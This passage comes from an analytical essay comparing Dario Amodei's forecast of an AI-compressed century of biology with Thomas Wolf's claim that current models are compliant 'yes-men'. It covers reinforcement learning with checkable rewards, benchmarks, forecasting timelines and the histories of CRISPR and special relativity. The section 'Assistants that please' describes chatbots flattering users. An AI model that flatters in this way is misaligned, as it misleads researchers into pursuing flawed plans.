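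### Rewarding success instead of likelihood

A stronger reply to the claim about likelihood is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for success. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the checker that scores the model's attempts may be an answer key, software tests, a program that verifies proofs, or another model trained to judge.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 partly in this way. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format, regardless of how it reasoned. Unusual reasoning that reached the right answer therefore earned as much as conventional reasoning.

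Wolf could still be right if reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning that the pre-trained model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the theoretical case for this view, which is that a model learns from its own attempts and so can't be rewarded for a solution it never produces. The paper nevertheless argues that a model can master small steps and combine them into long chains of reasoning that it did not have before. The question was still in dispute in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

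In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language in which they could check every step. It has 20 letters and rules for replacing short strings with single letters, such as *dff* with *b*. They pre-trained a small model on chains of single replacements, then gave it long strings and rewarded it only if it ended on the right letter in the right format. They also limited its answers to a length too short for solving the harder problems one replacement at a time, so it needed shortcuts that combine several replacements, which they had never shown it.

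Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model first got better at single replacements, then began to combine them, and later reused the combinations that worked. This happened reliably only if its pre-training had included enough unbroken runs of replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the model learns basic components in pre-training and learns to combine them into procedures through reinforcement learning.

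They found much the same when Qwen3-4B, a small open LLM, simplified logic circuits. The model even used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

These are toy problems, but they are enough to show that "predict the most likely thing" is a poor description of a model after reinforcement learning. They also show that the method needs a defined target and an automatic way to check for it. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose each target, and a program could tell at once whether the model had reached it. Nobody has a program that can judge whether a question is worth asking, so the difficulty Wolf raised remains even though the reply refutes his claim about likelihood. This lack of checkers is also the one point on which Amodei admitted some doubt.

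### Assistants that please

The phrase "yes-men" best describes the way chatbots talk to people. Siegler complained that they almost always respond positively when asked for an opinion, and wrote that he would love one to tell him that an idea of his was stupid. In science, this encouragement can lead a researcher to spend months on a flawed plan when a blunt colleague might have found the flaw quickly.

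Wolf grants that compliance is "perfect" for the field's main goal of building good assistants. But if the flattery comes from tuning models to please raters, different post-training should be able to remove it. Developers could plant errors in research proposals and reward the model for finding them. The training text also contains plenty of harsh reviews for it to imitate. Companies may choose not to make this change, partly because many customers enjoy praise.

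This reply answers the complaint about flattery but does little to answer Wolf's original complaint that models defer to textbooks. A frank model that shared every opinion of its field would have told Copernicus that the Earth does not move, while a flattering one would have encouraged him to continue. Flattery also matters less for an agent that works alone for a week, because it has nobody to please until it reports its results, but its deference to what it has read would still affect every experiment it chose.

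### Exams with known answers

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Wolf singles out Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Both consist of very hard questions that have definite answers and are usually written by people with doctorates. He says these are exactly the kind of exams he used to excel at, and that they test whether a model can find answers people already have. VentureBeat says these tests measure convergent thinking, which narrows down to one right answer, instead of divergent thinking, which opens up new possibilities.

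Companies competing for the best published score will put their effort into whatever raises it. Benchmarks have other faults. Fortune cites a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who found misaligned incentives, developers gaming the results, test material leaking into training data, and tests that do not measure what they are supposed to.

Reinforcement learning has strengthened Wolf's complaint since he made it. Developers can now use questions with checkable answers to train models as well as test them. This training lets a model do more than imitate likely text, but it also focuses the model more on questions that a machine can mark.

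In defence of closed questions, they let anyone verify a score, and a scientist who cannot solve hard problems will probably not know which new ones are worth posing. Skill at answering may therefore be necessary for a revolution, even if it is not enough. People also now ask more of models than benchmarks do. The mathematician Litt (2026) writes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems now resolve major open questions by themselves. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so that part of Wolf's complaint is out of date, although people had still posed the questions.

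Wolf proposed that developers should test for other abilities, including whether a model challenges its own training data. Fortune reports that he wanted the industry to rely in 2025 on two main types of benchmark, one that gives models tasks to carry out and one tailored to each use. These are more conventional tests, and neither would necessarily identify a model capable of revolutionary science. Hugging Face was already working on the second type with Your Bench, a program that helps people find the best model for a particular job.

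### Move 37 and the invention of Go

People who think AI is already original often point to a 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished experts and helped it win. The program estimated that a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move.

Wolf calls the move impressive but "essentially a straight-A student answer" to a question defined by the rules of Go, which fix the board, the legal moves and how the winner is decided. He thinks an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing Go, by searching all possible rules for a game more compelling than any that exists. In mathematics, he suggests, it might mean connecting unrelated fields to open up a new area of research. He expected AI to produce at least one exceptionally elegant proof soon, but would not count that as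 such a breakthrough.

Move 37 was improbable by human standards and it was right, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that trained machines can only do what is likely. In his answer, Wolf drops that idea and defends a different claim, about who sets the question. This is consistent with what he says about science, but it means he cannot also rely on the argument from likelihood.

Wolf's alternative, a machine that poses its own questions, is hard to pin down. A program could vary the rules of a game, play each version against itself, and keep those with short rules, close contests and room for skill. If it found a game better than Go, Wolf could say that its designers had posed the question by deciding what makes a game good. A critic could likewise say that CRISPR answered an existing question, since biologists had long wanted an easier way to edit genes. Almost any discovery looks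 like an answer once somebody has put the question into words. To keep his distinction useful, Wolf would need to say how much of the question people can supply before the discovery stops counting as the machine's own.

Noam Brown of OpenAI has made a similar distinction. After his company's model produced major results in 2026, he said that it "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. This is close to Wolf's example for mathematics.

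### What counts as a current trend

Wolf limited his forecast to current trends, so whether it can be proved wrong depends on what counts as a current trend. If every later improvement in AI counts, a single scientific revolution made by AI would refute him. But no result could refute him if any method that succeeds is treated as new.

Wolf's essay suggests a fairer reading, in which reasoning models mostly continue the trend he describes. That trend is to train models on questions with known answers, test them on similar questions, and make them compliant. Reasoning models already existed when he wrote, since DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier. Developers have since extended the same method to harder problems with great success. Litt points out that three years before his September 2026 essay, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and he expects progress to continue for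 at least another year.

Agents are a partial exception, because they get results from the world as well as from text. Suppose a coding agent reads in the official documentation that a command works, tries it, and sees the program fail. If developers reward the agent for working software, they reward it for believing the failure over the documentation. This is a small but real example of what Wolf asked for, a way to "incentivize them to question their knowledge". An agent in a laboratory could learn the same habit from experiments that contradict a textbook. But it would be learning to doubt facts that stand in the way of a goal, and somebody else would normally have chosen that goal.

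More radical changes would clearly fall outside the trend. The survey of scientific idea generation recommends looking beyond next-token prediction, for example to models that predict several tokens together, or to diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole text in stages. Wolf's forecast will have been right if the first AI to find its own revolutionary question needs such a design or a new kind of reward for good questions, but wrong if an LLM agent gets there after more of today's training on checkable tasks.

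## What the two sides share, what divides them, and the dates each implies

### What they agree on

Wolf accepts more of Amodei's essay than his remark about wishful thinking suggests. Both men think rare advances account for most scientific progress. Amodei estimates perhaps one a year, and Wolf says they happen "maybe 1-2 times a year". Wolf explicitly agrees with Amodei about their importance and calls the rest of science "mostly noise".

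They also both point out that 25 years passed after the discovery of CRISPR before anybody proposed using it to edit genes. Amodei thinks the delay suggests that smarter scientists would have made the connection sooner, while Wolf thinks it suggests that science needs people who ask odd questions. Because they agree on the facts, the example cannot settle the dispute until somebody works out what kept biologists from seeing the use earlier.

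However, the two agree less than they seem to. Amodei counts advances in biology alone, while Wolf seems to count them across all of science and says they usually win Nobel Prizes. If a third of Wolf's advances fall in biology, the field gets one every year and a half to three years, so his standard is stricter than Amodei's. They also differ on how much ordinary work contributes. Amodei says that major discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology, which could leave nearly half to ordinary work, while Wolf's phrase "mostly noise" leaves almost none.

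### The claims in dispute

Three claims divide them:

- Originality is part of intelligence. Amodei assumes that it is, and Wolf thinks it is a separate disposition.
- Present methods of training will produce it. Amodei expects them to, and Wolf does not.
- New tools and techniques are the advances that matter most. Amodei thinks so, at least in biology, whereas Wolf mostly has changes of concept in mind.

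Amodei includes creativity in his definition of intelligence, but that does not show that creativity increases with intelligence. In the same footnote, he mentions that some researchers see intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, while others find a general factor, known as *g*, behind many of them. He leaves this debate for another time, although Wolf's objection depends on its outcome. Even a firm answer about people might not apply to models. The general factor describes how test scores vary from person to person, and training a model on mathematics could produce a mixture of abilities that no person has.

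Wolf makes two claims. The weaker is that good marks do not make someone original, in which case more training on exam questions would not change a model's originality. The stronger is that he was no Einstein partly *because* he was good at school. If that applies to models, the same training would make them less original. A test in which originality stayed flat while exam scores rose would support only the weaker claim.

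Wolf also writes of the "guts" it took to propose special relativity. Scientists who challenge accepted beliefs risk ridicule and their careers. A model has no career to lose, so it may not need that courage. It would still need the judgment to know which accepted belief to doubt, which looks much more like the problem-solving ability Amodei describes.

Both sides based their forecasts about training on current methods, and described them in similar words. Anthropic (2025) forecast powerful AI "based on current research trajectories" in a submission to the White House's science office dated 6 March 2025, the day Wolf published his essay. Wolf forecast yes-men on the basis of "current trends". Neither explained how much developers could change their methods before they were no longer following the current trajectory or trend, so the dispute about training is partly about whether to call a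 successful method a continuation of current methods or a departure from them.

### Tools and concepts

Amodei's list of major discoveries has seven entries, and six of them are tools, techniques or therapies. The seventh covers conceptual insights, such as the germ theory of disease and the link between the immune system and cancer. In a footnote, Amodei thanks Parag Mallick, who reviewed a draft, for suggesting that entry. In another, he quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner as saying that science depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". Amodei's guesses about what AI might discover are again mostly methods for controlling biology: more selective gene editing, better cell therapies, smaller implants, and ways to regrow tissue or to turn the immune system on and off.

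Wolf's main examples are Copernicus, special relativity and CRISPR. Copernicus and Einstein had to reject something that nearly everybody believed. The inventors of CRISPR editing did not, because using CRISPR to edit genes doesn't contradict its role in bacterial defence. Wolf describes paradigm shifts as though questioning what everyone believes and considering an entirely different use for something familiar were the same thing. A model could do the second without ever contradicting a textbook.

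Both men could therefore be right about what AI will do. If AI invented ten new ways a year to watch or alter cells but never overturned an established belief, Amodei would get most of the progress in biology he forecast, and Wolf would be right that AI was not revolutionary. But the fear that opens Wolf's essay, that AI won't deliver a compressed century at all, would be wrong for biology, where tools alone would have delivered one. Wolf could still be right about physics, for which Amodei made no such forecast.

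Alzheimer's disease is harder to fit into this division. Amodei writes that its cause is somehow related to a protein called beta-amyloid but that the details are very complex. He is optimistic because he thinks better measuring tools are exactly what the problem needs. If he is right, an AI that tirelessly invents instruments will be enough. If researchers have been looking in the wrong place, somebody may first have to doubt the question they are asking. But a precise enough measurement can force researchers to doubt it, so a good tool might be enough even then.

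### Why "novel" and "useful" resist agreement

Even if the two men settled on a type of advance, they might disagree about whether AI had made one. RAND, an American research institute, published the commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) three months after Wolf's essay. The commentary discusses a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that top scientists said the company's models o3 and o4-mini produced "legitimately good and useful novel ideas".

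The commentary's objection is that "useful" and even "novel" are vague. It is fairly easy to produce a correct new result, for example by combining several well-known facts to derive one that nobody has written down. It is harder to produce one that is interesting and important, which researchers judge partly by its beauty and by whether its topic is in fashion. Credit is also difficult to assign after scientists pass an idea back and forth with a chatbot. RAND therefore expected several years of "messy middle ground", in which some experts would call an AI's contribution groundbreaking and others would call it obvious.

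RAND also separates discoveries that are essentially computational, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, from new conceptual ideas, which people can understand from an explanation in words and then build on. One example of a conceptual idea is August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring, prompted by a daydream of a snake eating its own tail.

This division differs from Wolf's and from the one between tools and concepts. Kekulé solved a puzzle that chemists already had, so his ring passes RAND's test but might fail Wolf's, which requires a new question. Optogenetics is a tool, but the idea of making a neuron fire with light fits in a sentence anyone can understand, and it could lead to thousands of experiments. Two people who say they are waiting for AI to make a "real" discovery may therefore mean different things.

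The difficulty is less severe in mathematics. RAND thought early success was most likely there because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians also agree in advance that a proof matters if it settles a famous open problem. The difficulty remains in fields where people must judge a result by what it leads to.

That judgment is slow, and it delays any test of Amodei's forecast. Suppose major discoveries arrive independently of one another, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of exactly $k$ in one year is then

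$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

At the old rate of one major discovery a year, there would be four or more in only about 2% of years, and at ten a year there would be fewer than four in only about 1%. A single year's count would therefore nearly settle whether AI had raised the rate tenfold, if biologists could recognise a major discovery when it was made. But Amodei's discoveries count as major because of the work that follows from them, and Wolf's win prizes "once everybody has taken stock of the impact", so biologists could not make the count until later.

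### How much the dispute matters for the pace of progress

Amodei gets his headline figure by multiplication. If biologists make one major discovery a year and AI raises that to ten, the 50 to 100 discoveries that would have taken 50 to 100 years will take 5 to 10.

A slightly fuller calculation shows what depends on Wolf's objection. Let $L$ be the share of today's progress that comes from rare advances, $a$ the factor by which AI speeds those up, and $b$ the factor by which it speeds up everything else. The overall speed-up is

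$$S = L\,a + (1 - L)\,b.$$

If AI makes rare advances ten times as common but doesn't change the pace of other work, $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 1. If it is an excellent student who speeds up ordinary work tenfold but has no revolutionary ideas, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 10. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The value of 0.9 for $L$ is not Amodei's figure, but lies somewhere between his "more than half" and Wolf's "mostly noise".

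| Share from rare advances ($L$) | Speed-up of rare advances ($a$) | Speed-up of the rest ($b$) | Overall speed-up ($S$) | Years for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 18 |

With $L$ at 0.9, a century of progress takes about 11 years if AI helps with rare advances too, as Amodei expects, and about 53 if it helps only with the rest. Even the yes-men Wolf describes would nearly double the pace of science, which is a large effect for a technology he expects to disappoint.

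With $L$ at 0.5, the lowest value consistent with Amodei's essay, it makes no difference which kind of work AI speeds up. A country of geniuses and a country of excellent students would each complete the century's progress in about 18 years. The dispute matters so much only because both men agree that rare advances dominate. Wolf's warning is so serious because he dismisses other work as noise. If $L$ were 0.99, a tenfold gain in ordinary work would save only about eight of the hundred years.

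### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is that rare advances and ordinary work depend on each other. The formula adds them up as if a surplus of one could make up for a lack of the other. In the 11-year century, biologists would have 110 years' worth of major discoveries but only 11 years' worth of the work that turns discoveries into treatments. If medicine needs both in their old proportions, the slower one sets the pace, and the speed-up is

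$$S = \min(a, b).$$

In that case both extreme scenarios, with one factor at 10 and the other at 1, produce no speed-up. The right formula probably lies between this one and the first, since some discoveries are useful at once and others need decades of improvement.

Ordinary work may also produce rare advances. A routine series of measurements may include one that makes no sense, and more measurements mean more such surprises. Suppose a tenfold increase in ordinary work makes rare advances $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times as common, even though the AI never has a revolutionary idea. With $L$ at 0.9, the overall speed-up rises from 1.9 to about 3.8, and the century of progress takes 26 years instead of 53. The square root is arbitrary, but any link of this kind weakens Wolf's conclusion without contradicting his view of how models think.

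Major discoveries also help routine work, because a new microscope gives ordinary biologists more to find. The two are hard to separate even in Amodei's own list of discoveries. He counts genome sequencing as a major discovery and points out that its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. Much of that fall must come from patient engineering, which Wolf would presumably count as noise.

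The formula also assumes that the hundredth discovery is no harder than the first. The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, recalls that respected researchers were recently asking whether ideas were getting harder to find, because science seemed to need ever more people to keep going at a fraction of its old pace. Smith is now optimistic and thinks AI can do things that human researchers can't do even in groups. Even if ideas are getting harder to find, Amodei's forecast could still hold, since he predicts only what human biologists would have achieved, and they would have run into the same hard problems. But they would also have had a century to train more biologists, and AI would have to make up for that growth too.

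Finally, a single value of $a$ hides differences between fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no expense, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI working on mathematics can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts for each success. In biology, an AI that makes ten times as many proposals, with the same share of them right, needs ten times as many experiments to test them. How much it speeds up research will depend on how much its guesses improve and how many laboratories are available to test them. Zitnik expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps reviewing hypotheses against the results. This is closer to the "co-pilot" Wolf described in October 2025 than to Amodei's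 virtual biologist.

### Amodei's dates and Wolf's condition

Amodei's forecast for biology consists of a date for the arrival of powerful AI and a period of 5 to 10 years after it. He has restated the date several times but has not changed the length of the period.

In October 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. He also wrote that the medical advances he listed might all be achieved in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036, if AI developed on an "aggressive" schedule.

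In its submission of March 2025, Anthropic said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It said more firmly that such technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission more firmly still, saying that it expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had offered 2026 only as an early possibility. Anthropic also set a slightly lower standard for powerful AI in the submission than Amodei had in his essay. It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, where he had described systems smarter than them, and it left out the millions of fast copies on which much of his argument about biology relies.

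In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. By June, he thought it likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. The table adds his 5 to 10 years to each date, using the early forecasts as stated and leaving out the "much longer" he allowed for.

| Forecast | Powerful AI | Century of biology complete |
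|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | As early as 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or 2027 | Late 2031 to 2037 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Early 2027 to early 2028 | 2032 to early 2038 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Mid-2032 to mid-2038 |

In the 20 months between the first and last of these forecasts, the earliest date for powerful AI became roughly a year later. A forecast that keeps getting pushed back deserves some suspicion, but Amodei also became more confident over that time, going from "could" to "likely". The firmest version, on Anthropic's website, is the easiest to check. The period it covers had begun by December 2026 and ends within months.

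Amodei has since argued for slowing AI development, which would delay his own forecast. In September 2026 he said that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, companies could use the time to make AI much safer, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Adding one or two years to his June dates puts the end of the compressed century between 2033 and 2040. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

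Wolf gives no date. He says that somebody must first find a way to make models question what they know, which could happen soon or never. This makes his view harder to disprove, and it can be compared with Amodei's dates only indirectly. If powerful AI seems to have arrived by 2028 but biologists still make about one major discovery a year in the mid-2030s, Wolf will look right, although slow laboratories or regulators could produce the same result.

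### Forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, recently reached dates close to Amodei's by a different route. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone is closer to Amodei's powerful AI. If it arrived at the end of 2027, his 5 to 10 years would end between late 2032 and late 2037.

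Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on a combined score from many tests, up from about 15. It estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

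METR then estimated that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it said this was a subjective guess. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits Lifland and colleagues' estimate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast because of AI. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

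The group's record is another reason for caution. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they changed their minds sharply. The speed-up they now believe in had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

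They have also been wrong in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the same scenario. To their credit, these forecasters publish their errors, but a date that can move so far in a few months should not carry much weight.

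What METR measured matters more to the dispute with Wolf than the date does. Most of the tests in its combined score have a clear goal and a verifiable result, so the score could rise twice as fast even if models made no progress in choosing questions.

One of Lifland and colleagues' methods does address the ability Wolf cares about. It extrapolates "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. In their fuller model, the median of the runs that matched METR's estimates had AI with the taste of a typical researcher by September 2026. But they inferred that level from what it would take to reproduce the speed-up in the model, not from watching an AI choose experiments.

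A superhuman AI researcher would be strong evidence against Wolf if it chose its own research problems well, but the definition does not quite require that. A company might prefer a vast number of fast, competent AI researchers to a few brilliant people because the AIs could try every mediocre idea. This approach works better in AI research than in biology because AI experiments run on computers and often return a score.

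## Evidence from the history of discoveries

Amodei and Wolf both rely on the 25-year delay before anybody used CRISPR to edit genes, but neither essay accurately describes what biologists knew during those years. Wolf credits Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier with the idea of gene editing, and says that biologists had considered CRISPR a bacterial immune system "since the 80s". Amodei calls it a component of the bacterial immune system "that's been known since the 1980s", which could mean that biologists knew about the immunity or only about the DNA. The difference matters because biologists could not have found a new use for this defence system before learning that CRISPR was one.

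### CRISPR from 1987 to 2013

In the 1980s, biologists did not know that CRISPR gives bacteria immunity to viruses. *Nucleotide sequence of the iap gene, responsible for alkaline phosphatase isozyme conversion* (Ishino, Shinagawa and colleagues, 1987) describes an unrelated gene in *E. coli* and, next to it, a short DNA sequence that occurs five times, with a different stretch of 32 DNA letters between each repeat and the next. The researchers could not explain the pattern and left it out of their abstract. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre write in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (2018) that hardly anyone could have guessed its function then, because biologists had sequenced too little DNA, especially from viruses. Ishino has an interest in saying so because he missed the function himself, but later events support him.

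The geneticist Eric Lander recounts in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) that Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, later found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and spent the next decade trying to explain them. He and others guessed that the repeats regulated genes, repaired DNA or helped cells divide up their chromosomes, but all these guesses proved wrong.

In August 2003 Mojica pasted the stretches between the repeats, called spacers, into a program that searches DNA databases. He had tried this before and found nothing, but the databases had grown since then. This time one spacer matched a virus that infects *E. coli*, and the strain carrying that spacer was resistant to the virus. Within a week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA that invades the same kinds of microbe. He concluded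 that microbes store pieces of their invaders' DNA to recognise the invaders later.

Four journals rejected Francisco Mojica's paper linking CRISPR to viruses before a fifth published it in February 2005. Two French groups published the same link that year. *CRISPR Provides Acquired Resistance Against Viruses in Prokaryotes* (Barrangou, Fremaux and colleagues, 2007) then tested the idea by exposing bacteria to viruses. The survivors had copied pieces of viral DNA into their CRISPR spacers, and adding or removing particular spacers changed their resistance.

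Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed in 2008 that CRISPR attacks DNA, and predicted that it could be useful outside bacteria. They applied for a patent that covered editing genes in plants and animals, but abandoned it because they lacked the experiments. The proposal that Wolf credits to Doudna and Charpentier was therefore about four years old in 2012. That year, they showed in a test tube that they could direct the protein Cas9 to cut DNA at a place they chose. Virginijus Siksnys's group in Vilnius had submitted a similar result two months before they did, but the first journal it went to rejected it. In January 2013, Feng Zhang and George Church each reported editing DNA in human cells.

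Lander led the institute where Zhang worked, and *A Whig History of CRISPR*, a post on the blog Genotopia, asks whether Lander's history was self-interested. The quarrel is mostly about credit for the last steps. The dates up to 2007 come from published papers, and Ishino and his co-authors give the same ones.

| Starting point | Years until somebody proposed gene editing (2008) | Years until programmable cutting (2012) |
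|---|---|---|
| Repeats reported, 1987 | 21 | 25 |
| Link to viruses published, 2005 | 3 | 7 |
| Immune function shown, 2007 | 1 | 5 |

### What the shorter gap does to each argument

Amodei uses the 25 years as evidence that smarter scientists would have made the connection sooner. But for about the first 16 years, the databases lacked the viral sequences that gave the answer. An AI that had read everything in 1995 would probably have failed to find it, as Mojica did on his earlier attempts. The AI might have asked for more sequencing, but then progress would have been limited by a lack of data, which Amodei himself lists as a constraint.

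The four years after 2008 also give Amodei's argument little support. Cas9 cannot cut without a small RNA molecule that nobody had found by 2008. Charpentier and Jörg Vogel reported it in 2011, after sequencing all the RNA in a bacterium for other reasons. An AI could have proposed that experiment earlier, but it could hardly have deduced the molecule from the literature of 2008.

Part of his argument still holds. Lander points out that biologists found the repeats, their function and the missing RNA through open-ended searches of large datasets, often public ones. A machine could have rerun Mojica's search whenever the databases grew. If other scientists had believed its results, it would also have saved some of the 18 months he spent looking for a journal. In total, it would probably have saved a few years, not 25. Biologists also had to understand bacterial immunity before they could turn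 it into a tool, which supports McCarty's view that new tools come from a deeper understanding of cells.

The correction removes from Wolf's example the long period in which everybody knew what CRISPR was for and nobody thought of another use. Somebody proposed using it for gene editing within about a year of the decisive experiment. By then, biologists had also already posed the problem of gene editing. They had understood since the mid-1990s that they could edit a gene efficiently if they could cut both strands of the DNA at a chosen place, and they had built two families of proteins to do this. Both were laborious to use because each new target required a new protein. Zhang was looking for something better when he heard a talk about CRISPR in February 2011.

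Mojica fits Wolf's argument better than Doudna and Charpentier do. He chose a question that hardly anyone else cared about and worked on it for ten years, and one journal told him that the answer lacked "novelty and importance". But he did not contradict any textbook, and he found the answer through a routine search. The history of CRISPR thus supports Wolf's claim that choosing the question is the hard part, but not his claim that a breakthrough requires people to doubt what they have learned.

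### Einstein's exam

Wolf says history is full of geniuses who struggled as students, and cites Einstein's failure in the entrance exam for ETH, the technical university in Zurich. Einstein took it in October 1895, aged 16. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *ETH Entrance Examination and Aargau Kantonsschule*, he was two years below the normal age of admission and had no school certificate, so he needed special permission.

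The exam had a general part, which included literature, political history and German, and a scientific part. The Einstein Papers Project attributes Einstein's failure to the general part. Its editors infer that he did well in science, because the physics professor invited him to attend lectures normally closed to failed candidates. Einstein later wrote that he had deserved to fail.

Einstein's other marks were good. The head of his Munich school looked them up in 1929, after a newspaper called Einstein a very bad student. Open Culture's *Albert Einstein's Grades* (2020) reports that, on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), he got 1s and 2s in Greek, Latin and mathematics, and by the end always a 1 in mathematics. FactMyth's *Einstein Was a Poor Student* lists 6s in algebra, geometry, physics and history and a 3 in French on his Swiss leaving certificate of 1896, where 6 was the best mark.

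Wolf ends his essay by asking for "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". Einstein was an A student who did that. He was also defiant. He left his Munich school early because he could not bear its authoritarian manner, according to Einstein-Website, and a teacher there told him he would never get anywhere. His case shows that top marks and defiance can go together, which counts a little against Wolf's stronger claim that success at school makes people less original.

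### Special relativity

Wolf admires the "guts" it took to assume that the speed of light is the same for everyone. The assumption defied common sense, but the evidence was mostly on its side. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell had found that light travels at

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_0 \varepsilon_0}},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ describe magnetism and electricity in empty space. The formula doesn't contain the speed of the observer. Physicists took $c$ to be the speed of light through an invisible medium, the ether, and expected the Earth's motion through the ether to affect their measurements.

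In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles, and recombined them to produce a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the ether existed, the pattern should have moved by about 0.4 of a fringe as they turned the apparatus, but it moved by less than a twentieth of that.

Hendrik Lorentz explained such failures with equations that he completed in 1904. For an observer moving at speed $v$, they replace the time $t$ of an event at position $x$ with

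$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

Lorentz treated $t'$ as a mathematical aid and continued to believe in a true time and an ether. In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and the speed of light does not depend on the speed of its source. He concluded that $t'$ is the time a moving clock shows, and that the ether was unnecessary.

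Einstein's paper opens with a puzzle in Maxwell's theory and mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion. Historians disagree about how much the Michelson–Morley result influenced him, and he later gave more weight to older measurements of starlight and light in moving water. He had begun thinking about Maxwell's theory at his Swiss school, when even universities seldom taught it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Formative Years II*. He took the equations and measurements more seriously than his elders did, and gave up a belief about time that nobody had tested at high speeds.

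This supports Amodei's view, because a well-read machine in 1904 would have had nearly everything it needed. But Lorentz, who had won a Nobel Prize and knew the equations as well as anyone, had it too, and he kept the ether. His case is a strong historical example of Wolf's distinction between mastering a theory and being willing to give part of it up.

### Copernicus and McClintock

Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Wolf says that he did so against all the knowledge of his day. But Copernicus knew that Aristarchus had proposed the idea some 1,800 years earlier, and he relied heavily on the observations of Ptolemy, whose system he was replacing. One of his motives was to restore the ancient rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles, which he thought Ptolemy had broken.

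Of Wolf's examples, Copernicus came closest to defying the evidence. His system predicted the positions of the planets no more accurately than Ptolemy's, as the historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957). If the Earth moved, the stars should have appeared to shift during the year, but nobody could detect this shift until the 1830s. Copernicus correctly replied that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. An AI rewarded for accurate predictions would have had little reason to prefer his theory in 1543.

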